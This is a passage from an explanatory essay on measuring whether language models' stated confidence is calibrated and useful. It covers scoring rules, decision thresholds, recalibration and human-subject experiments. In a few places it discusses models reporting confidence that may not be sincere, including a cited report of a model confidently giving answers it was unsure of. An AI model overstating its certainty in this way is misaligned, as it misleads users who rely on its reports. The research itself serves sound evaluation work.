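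Splitting the task into separate calls for the answer, the confidence and the decision helped. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 8, it raised the average score on medical exam questions from −0.57 to −0.16. Listing the same three steps in one prompt did not help consistently, which may explain why telling the models in RiskEval to use their confidence made little difference.

In Moon's version of this check, the prompt showed the model the question and its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold for answering exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 small models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 with its own answer present, but on ordinary questions, where the prompt stated no probability, raising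 the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed its abstention rate by only about 3 points. A model can therefore partly apply a rule to a probability it is given without applying that rule to its own confidence.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers compared the final-layer scores of words that begin an answer with those of words that begin a reply like "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the earlier layers pushed toward an answer, and later parts that pushed toward abstaining were often too weak to reverse this. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. The unanswerable questions had no available answer,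 so the finding may not apply to questions where the model is merely unsure.

These results make a poor decision rule the more likely explanation for RiskEval's failures, although nobody has run the same checks on RiskEval's models. They don't show that those models' reports were sincere. If a model answers regardless of its confidence, a tester can't use its choices to tell a sincere report from an insincere one. The sufficiency test has the same weakness, because a model that always takes the same action passes it automatically. To check a model's stated confidence against its choices, a tester therefore needs a prompt under which the model sometimes answers and sometimes abstains.

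## Checking stated confidence against outcomes

A tester can still check a model that never abstains, because its answers are right or wrong. A calibration test needs only a stated probability and a grade for each answer, so it works on any model that will give a number. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Choose questions with known answers.
2. Ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is right.
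3. Grade each answer.
4. Group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

### Choices that change the result

The tester can ask for the probability before the model answers, in the same response as the answer, or in a later message. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on computer-terminal tasks, asks beforehand. The model sees only the task instructions and gives five estimates, which the researchers average. Averaging removes some random variation, so a user who asks once will get a noisier number than the test did.

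A tester can also ask about several candidate answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models give a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the probabilities if they didn't add up to 1. Rescaling can change the probabilities a lot. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models about each of four options separately. When they presented each option as the model's own answer, the four probabilities added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how they asked. If a model gives its top option 90% and the others 60%, 50% and 50%, rescaling turns the 90% into 36%, so the same model could look overconfident before rescaling and underconfident after it.

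Grading errors look like miscalibration. If a model's stated confidence is 98% and it is right 98% of the time, but the grader rejects one right answer in 20, its measured accuracy is 93%. Testers also differ in how they treat unusable answers. *Blind Spots* counts attempts that end in an error as failures. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of 230 logic problems from a law school admission test. They also dropped 54 responses such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which may well have come from the questions where the models were least confident.

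Small samples inflate ECE, because it averages the sizes of the gaps, and chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. In a group of $n$ answers with a true accuracy of $p$, the average chance gap is about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 20 answers and an accuracy of 0.8, that is 0.07. So a perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 questions in ten equal groups would have an ECE of about 0.07, and with 2,000 questions, about 0.02. Repeated attempts at one task add less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks, so *Blind Spots* calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks.

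### Splitting the Brier score

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always stating its average accuracy, as in the 0.7/0.7 report, so a tester also needs a measure of discrimination. The Brier score reflects both, and it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(s_k-p_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar p)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

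Here $s_k$ is the stated confidence in group $k$, $p_k$ is the group's accuracy and $\bar p$ is the accuracy over all $N$ answers. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, so more of it lowers the score. The split is exact if every answer in a group has the same stated confidence. For the example of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, it gives:

| Report | Calibration | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
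|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95/0.75 | 0.0325 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.2025 |
| 0.7/0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9/0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 1/0 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Brier scores are hard to compare between models because they include outcome variance, which depends only on how often the model is right. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.0475. This is far better than a score of 0.17, even though nobody could use the model's reports to pick out its wrong answers.

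### This response or the model's success rate

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the chance that a particular answer is right can differ from the chance that the model will get the question right. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish response calibration, which compares confidence with whether a particular answer is right, from capability calibration, which compares it with $\mu$, the share of all possible attempts at the question that would be right.

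Suppose that in half of its attempts at each problem, a model finds a solution it can check. In those attempts it reports 0.9 confidence and is right 90% of the time. In the other half it guesses, reports 0.3 confidence and is right 30% of the time. Its reports are perfectly calibrated for individual responses, but it never reports its overall success rate on each problem, which is 0.6. If it always reported 0.6, its confidence would match that success rate but would not show which answers were guesses.

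Yang and colleagues prove a relation between the two Brier scores:

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{question}} = \text{Brier}_{\text{response}} - \text{average of } \mu(1-\mu)$$

The relation assumes that the model reports the same confidence on a question whichever answer it gives. Always reporting 0.6 meets this assumption, and it scores 0 for questions and 0.24 for responses. The 0.9 and 0.3 reports depend on the answer, so the relation fails for them. They score 0.09 for questions and 0.15 for responses, which is worse than always reporting 0.6 for questions but better for responses.

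Someone reading an answer needs the probability that this particular answer is correct, while someone deciding whether to give the model a task needs its success rate over repeated attempts. Yang and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 attempts per question, then tried to predict whether at least one of 64 attempts would succeed. For the open model Qwen3-8B on a set of maths problems, predictions based on whether one attempt had been right had a mean squared error of 0.154. Predictions from a probe trained on success rates and given only the question had an error of 0.013.

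### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic problems and when judging whether a supplied answer was fabricated, but all but the smallest model were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension.

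Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of a single task. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables provide the true probability for any predicted age, so the test doesn't depend on chance in individual outcomes.

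When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When the margin was 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the harder task and underconfident on the easier one, a pattern psychologists have long found in people and call the hard–easy effect.

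This pattern doesn't require any bias toward confidence. The 0.7/0.7 report is perfectly calibrated, yet it is 20 points too low on the easy questions and 20 points too high on the hard ones. Any report that responds too weakly to difficulty will show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues explain theirs in roughly this way. The overall gap of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a larger share of easy questions would have shrunk it.

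The five models sold as reasoning models responded to difficulty much better than the six ordinary chat models:

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage was in judging how likely their guesses were to be right. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, stated about 80% confidence on average and hardly lowered it as the questions got harder. The life tables may have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorized them can take its confidence from them, so the result may not carry over to questions without such a table.

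### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn of a conversation, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the six open models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn. The difference averaged 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for a verbal scale. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

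ECE was also worse for answers in the model's turn, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. The MMLU test overstates the benefit of this. The researchers asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence for every option will tend to improve calibration. Tests without listed options, on maths, common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU, support the recommendation better. In those tests too, average confidence and ECE were higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 6 to 20 points depending on the test and method.

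Two reports that differ by 18 points can both be sincere only if the model's degree of belief in the answer also differs, and that belief may depend on who gave the answer. A model usually gives the answer it favours, so finding an answer in its own turn is some evidence that it favoured that answer. In the MMLU test the researchers had put the answers there, so the higher confidence could be a sincere response to a misleading prompt.

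### Figures for newer models

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average stated probability of success was 0.617, but it resolved only 10.3% of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351. Always answering "10%" would have given a better Brier score of about 0.09.

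The model's choice of problems probably widened this gap. If its estimates are noisy, the problems with high estimates will include many it overrated. The result is therefore a poor guide to the model's confidence on conjectures in general, but a good guide to what happens when a mathematician asks the model which problems it can solve.

The gap is smaller on ordinary questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, covers 123 answers to which GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. The average confidence was 98.5, and 82.9% of the answers were right, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The model gave almost all its answers a confidence in this range, so a user could learn little from the number even after correcting for the overconfidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more from answer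 to answer.

These figures come from outside researchers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that no major model release since GPT-4 has explicitly evaluated calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found the same in a smaller review of nine model families. Hu, Zhang and colleagues list reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and others, but the newest models on their list are GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the list doesn't show that the claim holds for the second half of 2026.

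Two later documents fit the claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, gives the shares of factual questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined. Its "Overconfidence" test scores whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. Neither measure compares a stated probability with accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has sections on factual errors and on honesty under pressure but none on calibration. The claim is well supported up to about May 2026, but after that it is plausible but unproven because both cards come from one company.

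### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If a model is reliably overconfident, software can correct its reports without changing the model. Temperature scaling does this with a single number $T$:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every probability toward 0.5. In the example of 100 graded answers, the model was right 90% of the time when it gave a confidence of 0.95 and half the time when it gave 0.75. The $T$ that best fits these answers, under the same logarithmic penalty that trains probes, is about 1.75. It lowers 0.95 to 0.84 and 0.75 to 0.65, but ECE falls only from 0.15 to 0.10 because no single $T$ can make both the small correction the first group needs and the large one the second needs.

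Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each stated probability with the accuracy observed at that level, provided that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises. Here it turns 0.95 into 0.9 and 0.75 into 0.5, and ECE on these answers falls to 0. If answers at 0.6 had been right 55% of the time and an equal number at 0.75 only 45%, it would have merged the two groups and reported 0.5 for both. It needs more graded answers because it can also fit chance variation in the results.

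Temperature scaling and isotonic regression don't add information about which answers are right. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 0.386 to 0.154 on questions about common misconceptions but left its AUROC at 0.794. Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Qwen3-8B's stated chances of answering difficult factual questions correctly, which lowered the question-level Brier score from 0.467 to 0.027. Corrected P(True) reached 0.028 and a probe 0.031. The similar scores from these three signals suggest that most of the gain came from learning that the model rarely gets these questions right.

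A correction can also fail on a new kind of question. Most models in Michael and colleagues' study were underconfident on science questions and overconfident on logic problems. A correction fitted to the science questions would raise the models' stated confidence, which would tend to worsen their overconfidence on the logic problems. The tester should therefore check a correction on the kind of question users will ask, not just on held-out questions from the set used to fit it.

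### Accurate reports that are not sincere

Recalibration can make a model's confidence report more accurate but less sincere. Suppose a model reports 0.75 confidence in answers that are right half the time, and software changes the report to 0.5 without changing the model. If the model's internal confidence is 0.75, the new number is more accurate but no longer matches it. If the internal confidence is 0.5 and the model was exaggerating, the same correction makes the report sincere. The calibration data are the same in both cases.

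Miscalibration doesn't prove insincerity either, since a report can be sincere but overconfident, as in the 0.95/0.75 example. Good calibration is some evidence about the model's internal state if the numbers come straight from the model and stay well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, because something in the model must then track its accuracy and affect its reports. This internal signal need not be the model's degree of belief, and the evidence is weaker if training has already taught the model which numbers to give on similar questions.

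Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A calibration test would not detect this if those answers were right about as often as their wording implied.

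## Calculating what a confidence report is worth to a decision

A calibration test counts a gap of 20 points the same whether or not it changes what anybody does. To put a value on a report, a tester needs to know what the user can do and what each outcome is worth to them. The calculation has three steps:

1. List the user's actions, and what each one pays if the answer is right and if it is wrong.
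2. Find the best action for a user who knows only the model's overall accuracy, then the best action for a user who also sees the stated confidence in each answer.
3. Work out what each user earns on the actual answers, and subtract.

This calculation is for an ideal user who takes every stated probability at face value and always picks the best action given that probability.

### From payoffs to a threshold

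*A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She loses 1 if she carries it and it rains, 2 if she carries it and the day is dry, 4 if she leaves it at home and it rains, and nothing if she leaves it and the day is dry. If the chance of rain is $x$, her expected loss is $2 - x$ with the umbrella and $4x$ without it, so she should carry it when $x$ is above 0.4. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are worth the same to her because she takes the umbrella either way, but a change from 0.39 to 0.41 alters her decision.

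The same reasoning gives a threshold for accepting a model's answer, which Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, write in terms of four payoffs:

$$t = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject it, and $b$ is how much worse it is to reject a right answer than to accept it. When rejecting costs nothing, the threshold is $L/(1+L)$. Rejecting often has a cost $C$, such as an expert's fee, which lowers the threshold to $(L-C)/(1+L)$. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for models deciding whether to answer. With $L = 4$, a fee of 2 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4.

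The harm an error does also varies between questions. Lei and colleagues had language models compare questions four at a time and pick those where a failure would do the most and the least harm, then used the results to set a penalty for failure on each of 15,000 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, but Gemini scored higher on their utility scale, 0.82 against 0.73. One reason is that Gemini declined 92%, and Sol 62%, of the questions that called for a refusal. Those made up half of the questions, so a different mix could reverse the ranking. The comparison also used only whether a model answered, so it measures the value of the models' choices to answer or decline, not the value of their confidence reports.

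### One report, several users

The next table shows each user's gain over having no report, using the earlier example of a model that gets 90% of 50 easy questions right and 50% of 50 hard ones.

| Report (easy/hard) | L = 0.5, t = 0.33 | L = 2, t = 0.67 | L = 2.8, t = 0.74 | L = 4, t = 0.80 | L = 15, t = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95/0.75 | 0 | 0 | −14 | 25 | −30 |
| 0.7/0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
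| 0.9/0.5 | 0 | 25 | 31 | 25 | 0 |
| 1/0 | −12.5 | 25 | 31 | 25 | −30 |

An error in the report costs the user nothing unless it puts the number on the wrong side of their threshold. If it does, the average loss on each answer is

$$\frac{|p-t|}{1-t}$$

where $p$ is the true chance that the answer is right. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) uses differently scaled costs, which make the loss simply $|p-t|$. At $L = 2$, reading 0.75 instead of 0.5 loses 0.5 points on each of the 50 hard questions, which accounts for the 25 points the user would have gained from the 0.9/0.5 report. At $L = 0.5$ the same exaggeration is harmless, because both numbers are above the threshold.

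The sincere but overconfident report, 0.95/0.75, can be worse than no report. With no report, a user with $L = 2.8$ checks every answer and scores 0. With this one, the stated 0.75 is just above their threshold, so they accept every answer and score 70 − 84 = −14. A calibrated report can't lower an ideal user's average payoff, because the user makes the best choice for the true accuracy at each stated level. The calibrated report here adds the most, 33 points, for a user whose threshold is 0.7, the model's overall accuracy. Without a report, that user would do equally well by accepting or checking.

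The wording of a confidence prompt can change a decision when the model's score is close to the threshold. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent prompts about the same answer could shift the scores enough to change threshold-based decisions.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

A tester rarely knows the user's threshold. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, deal with this by averaging over all possible thresholds. In their Behavioral Alignment Score, accepting a right answer earns 1, accepting a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and rejecting earns 0. The loss is just $L$ written in terms of the threshold. A user accepts when the stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$, so only users with thresholds from 0 to $s$ contribute to the average. If every threshold is equally likely, a right answer scores

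$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s$$

and a wrong one scores

$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

A wrong answer at 0.80 therefore scores about −0.81, and one at 0.99 about −3.62. Cautious users with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99 are 9% of all users but account for 61% of that second penalty. A wrong answer at 1 would score minus infinity. Wu and colleagues avoid this by capping confidence at 0.9999, which makes the score −8.21. A cap of 0.999 would make it −5.91, so the score of a model that often reports full confidence depends partly on an arbitrary choice of cap. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies the score to AI agents, points out that one failure can dominate the result if the agent was nearly certain of success.

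If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the stated probability is $s$, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its slope, $1 - (1-p)/(1-s)$, is zero only at $s = p$. The expected score is highest at that point, so this is a proper scoring rule.

The score can distinguish between models with the same ECE. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 answers right. One always reports 61% confidence and the other always reports 99%. Both have an ECE of 0.19, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.196, but their Behavioral Alignment Scores are 0.42 and 0.07, respectively. Users with thresholds between 0.61 and 0.80 miss out on good answers from the underconfident model. The overconfident model scores lower because users with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.99 accept answers they should have checked, and errors do those users far more harm.

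### What twelve models' reports were worth

Wu and colleagues scored twelve models on short factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition maths (AIME). The models are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest, DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025. The table shows five of them. The number in brackets, calculated from the published accuracies, is what the model would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy on that test. A user with no report would earn the same amount, so the model's score minus this number is the average gain from the report.

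| Model | SimpleQA | MedQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.48 (0.05) | 0.76 (0.72) | 0.45 (0.30) |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.66 (0.01) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.57 (0.40) |
| GPT-4o | −1.30 (0.02) | 0.70 (0.70) | −5.06 (0.01) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 (0.02) | 0.57 (0.55) | −3.81 (0.00) |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 (0.00) | 0.39 (0.49) | −6.52 (0.01) |

All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so an ideal user would have done better by ignoring their confidence. Wu and colleagues interpret the larger models' positive MedQA scores as a sign that these models' confidence supports reliable decisions. But most of each score comes from the model usually being right. GPT-4o's confidence reports on MedQA were worth about nothing on average, and Phi-4's made decisions worse. The confidence reports of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on maths problems look more useful, but the test has only 60 problems and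 the margins of error are about 0.2.

As with the invented pair, ECE doesn't reflect the difference in score between Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model. On SimpleQA their ECEs were 0.68 and 0.69, but they scored −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with near-certainty.

Scores depended heavily on how the models were asked for their confidence. Wu and colleagues had five models list three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the most probable one. Llama's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, and GPT-4o mini's from −3.86 to −0.42. Accuracy and the ranking of answers hardly changed, so the scores rose mainly because the probabilities were less extreme. Asking for confidence in a separate step had mixed results, and adding that step to the three-candidate method lowered all five scores.

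Isotonic regression, fitted to 1,000 graded answers, brought the same five models' scores to between 0.00 and 0.03. For gpt-oss-120b, 50 graded answers worked about as well. But these models would also have scored between 0.00 and 0.02 if they had always stated their overall accuracy as their confidence. Recalibration therefore stopped the reports from doing harm, but the recalibrated reports added little or no value beyond the accuracy figure.

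Other utility scores need the same comparison. Subramani and colleagues' score, EURO, is 0 for a user who makes every choice wrongly and 1 for a user who makes every choice correctly. A model that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 confidence has a EURO of 0.75, averaged over thresholds, even though its reports don't help anyone.

### Choosing a score means choosing whose decisions count

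The Brier score is also an average over users' decisions, as is every other proper scoring rule apart from some technical exceptions. The general result comes from Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. Take a user with threshold $t$, and scale the costs so that accepting a wrong answer costs $t$ and rejecting a right one costs $1-t$. If $w(t)$ is the weight on that user, the penalties are

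$$\text{right answer: } \int_s^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \qquad \text{wrong answer: } \int_0^s t\,w(t)\,dt$$

Different weights produce the familiar scores:

| Score | Weight w(t) | Penalty for a right answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | (1 − s)² | s² |
| Logarithmic | 1/(t(1 − t)) | −ln s | −ln(1 − s) |
| Behavioral Alignment | 1/(1 − t) | 1 − s | −s − ln(1 − s) |

Wu and colleagues' formula gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the penalties in the last row. The Brier and logarithmic scores also have decision-theoretic derivations, although Wu and colleagues present this as something those scores lack. Medical researchers have long used the same payoffs at single thresholds, under the name "net benefit", as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains. The Behavioral Alignment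 Score is net benefit averaged over thresholds.

Levinstein interprets the weight as the probability of facing a decision multiplied by its stakes. The Brier and Behavioral Alignment scores can both treat every threshold as equally likely and still differ in the stakes they assign. For Brier, the two possible losses add up to the same total at every threshold. The Behavioral Alignment Score fixes the value of a right answer and lets the loss from a wrong one grow without limit, so cautious users count for much more. Wu and colleagues also tried giving these users extra weight, $3t^2$, which lowered GPT-4o's score on the maths problems from −5.06 to −13.61. Reporting the true probability is still the best policy under any positive weighting.

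The choice of weight can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than those of Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinitely bad logarithmic score. A single wrong forecast made with complete certainty is enough to produce such a score. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that the logarithmic score treats such a forecast as "an unforgivable sin".

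Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss at every threshold. If one forecaster's curve is lower throughout, every ideal user should prefer that forecaster, and the tester doesn't need to weight the thresholds. If the curves cross, the tester has to decide which users matter. Flores and colleagues propose averaging over only a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for a clinical decision. This seems the better default when the tester knows roughly who will use the model, since an average over all thresholds can depend heavily on thresholds that none of those users have.

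### Separating wrong beliefs from wrong choices

When a model makes the decision itself, it can lose value by misjudging the probability or by choosing badly given its own estimate. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two by giving models problems with stated costs and a known correct probability. Let $C$ be the average cost of an action under the correct probability. If $\hat a$ is the model's choice, $a_s$ the best choice for its stated probability and $a^*$ the best choice of all, then

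$$C(\hat a) - C(a^*) = \underbrace{C(a_s) - C(a^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{C(\hat a) - C(a_s)}_{\text{choice loss}}$$

Suppose the correct probability of an event is 0.3, a false alarm has a loss of 4 and a missed event has a loss of 6. Raising an alarm is then the better choice only when the probability is above 0.4. At 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for an alarm and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for silence. A model that reports 0.5 is above the threshold and should raise the alarm according to its own report, so its belief loss is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. If it stays silent anyway, its choice loss is −1 and the total is 0. In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues calculate regret as if the stated confidence were the true probability, so their measure captures only bad choices.

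Sun and colleagues showed each model a table of past cases, with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case. They asked for the probability and for decisions at nine thresholds in separate prompts. These are some of the average losses with five features, as a share of the largest possible loss:

| Model | Total | Belief loss | Choice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
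| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Reasoning lowered GPT-5.5's choice loss but made little difference to its belief loss. In a further test, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probabilities without the table of cases. With medium reasoning, it always chose the action those probabilities implied, but without reasoning it did so only 88% of the time. The model without reasoning seems to have trouble applying the costs, although it may also not have fully adopted the probabilities it was given.

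The belief loss is harder to interpret because the prompt didn't tell models that the correct probability depended only on how many features were present. A model could instead look only at past cases that matched the new one exactly. When Sun and colleagues rescored the answers by that method, GPT-5.5's total loss with medium reasoning fell to about zero. Exact matches were often scarce, so relying on them is a poor way to estimate a probability, but it is a different mistake from failing to read the table.

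### If the user doesn't take the number literally

All these calculations need an assumption about the user. Flores and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision-maker treats the score as a probability and picks the best threshold for their costs. Someone who has learned that a model is right 80% of the time whether it reports 61% or 99% confidence would make the same decisions with either model, and the difference between 0.42 and 0.07 would disappear. Similarly, learning to read 0.95 as 0.9 and 0.75 as 0.5 raises the user's gain at $L = 2$ from 0 to 25.

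A report can therefore be worth more or less than the ideal user's gain. It can be worth less because real users may ignore the number, misread it or trust the answer regardless. A tester can only find out whether it is worth more or less by watching people make decisions with the report.

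## Testing whether people decide better with the report

An experiment can measure how much the model's uncertainty report helps real people, who may have no better answer of their own when its stated confidence is low.

### Designing the experiment

A sound experiment takes four steps:

1. Randomly assign people to one of two groups.
2. Ask each person to answer every question before seeing the model's answer.
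3. Show both groups the model's answer, but show its stated confidence to only one of them. Then ask for a final answer.
4. Compare how often the groups' final answers are right, or what those answers earn if some errors cost more than others.

The control group has to see the model's answer without the confidence report. If the group worked unaided, the measured effect of the report would include the effect of the answer. Participants' first answers, recorded before they see the model's, show how the report changes decisions, because they separate people who gave up a right answer from people who kept a wrong one.

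Unless people are randomly assigned to see the report or not, it is hard to tell whether the report changes how well they decide. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, a team gave an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, then gave a final answer. Teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. One of the researchers used video recordings to note what each team relied on. The 2.2% of decisions based on the confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time, perhaps because teams mostly used the scores when they had nothing else to go on. Every team saw the scores, so the study can't show whether teams would have done better or worse without them.

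### More agreement without more accuracy

Trust, satisfaction and agreement with the model are easy to measure because they don't require an answer key. None of them shows that decisions improved. On questions with two options, let $q$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, and let $a_R$ and $a_W$ be the shares of its right and wrong answers that people accept. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

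A report that makes people accept more of the model's answers, right or wrong, raises both $a_R$ and $a_W$. If the model is right half the time, equal increases in the two cancel out.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 192 people saw eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. The control group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw either each word shaded by its token probability, a confidence score for each reasoning step, or one score for the whole response. Word shading raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw it accepted more right answers than the control group (89% against 83%) but also more wrong ones (57% against 52%), and their accuracy was 64.8%, against 65.7% in the control group.

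The other two formats didn't improve accuracy either. Scores for reasoning steps made people check less: they opened a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%. People's ratings of the system in the final questionnaire hardly differed between groups, so these effects would not have shown up in a satisfaction survey.

The experiment is weaker evidence that uncertainty information can't help. Each group gave only 384 answers, so a true gain of five points could easily have gone undetected. The signals may also have contained little useful information, whatever the format, because token probabilities partly measure uncertainty about wording, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select responses for the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

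### Hedges only help on the right answers

The wording of an answer's uncertainty affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". These figures don't show that the wording improves people's decisions.

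The grammatical form of a hedge may matter too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Later papers disagree about the effect on decisions overall. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the same study as finding no gain in accuracy.

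Their own experiment separates the effect of hedging from the effect of hedging in the right places. They showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which GPT-4.1 had to pick the piece a human partner described. Participants took the partner's role and said whether they would accept the model's choice, usually without seeing it. Only 36.4% of the choices were right. The last column, calculated from the acceptance rates, gives the share of choices that people correctly accepted or declined.

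| What people saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
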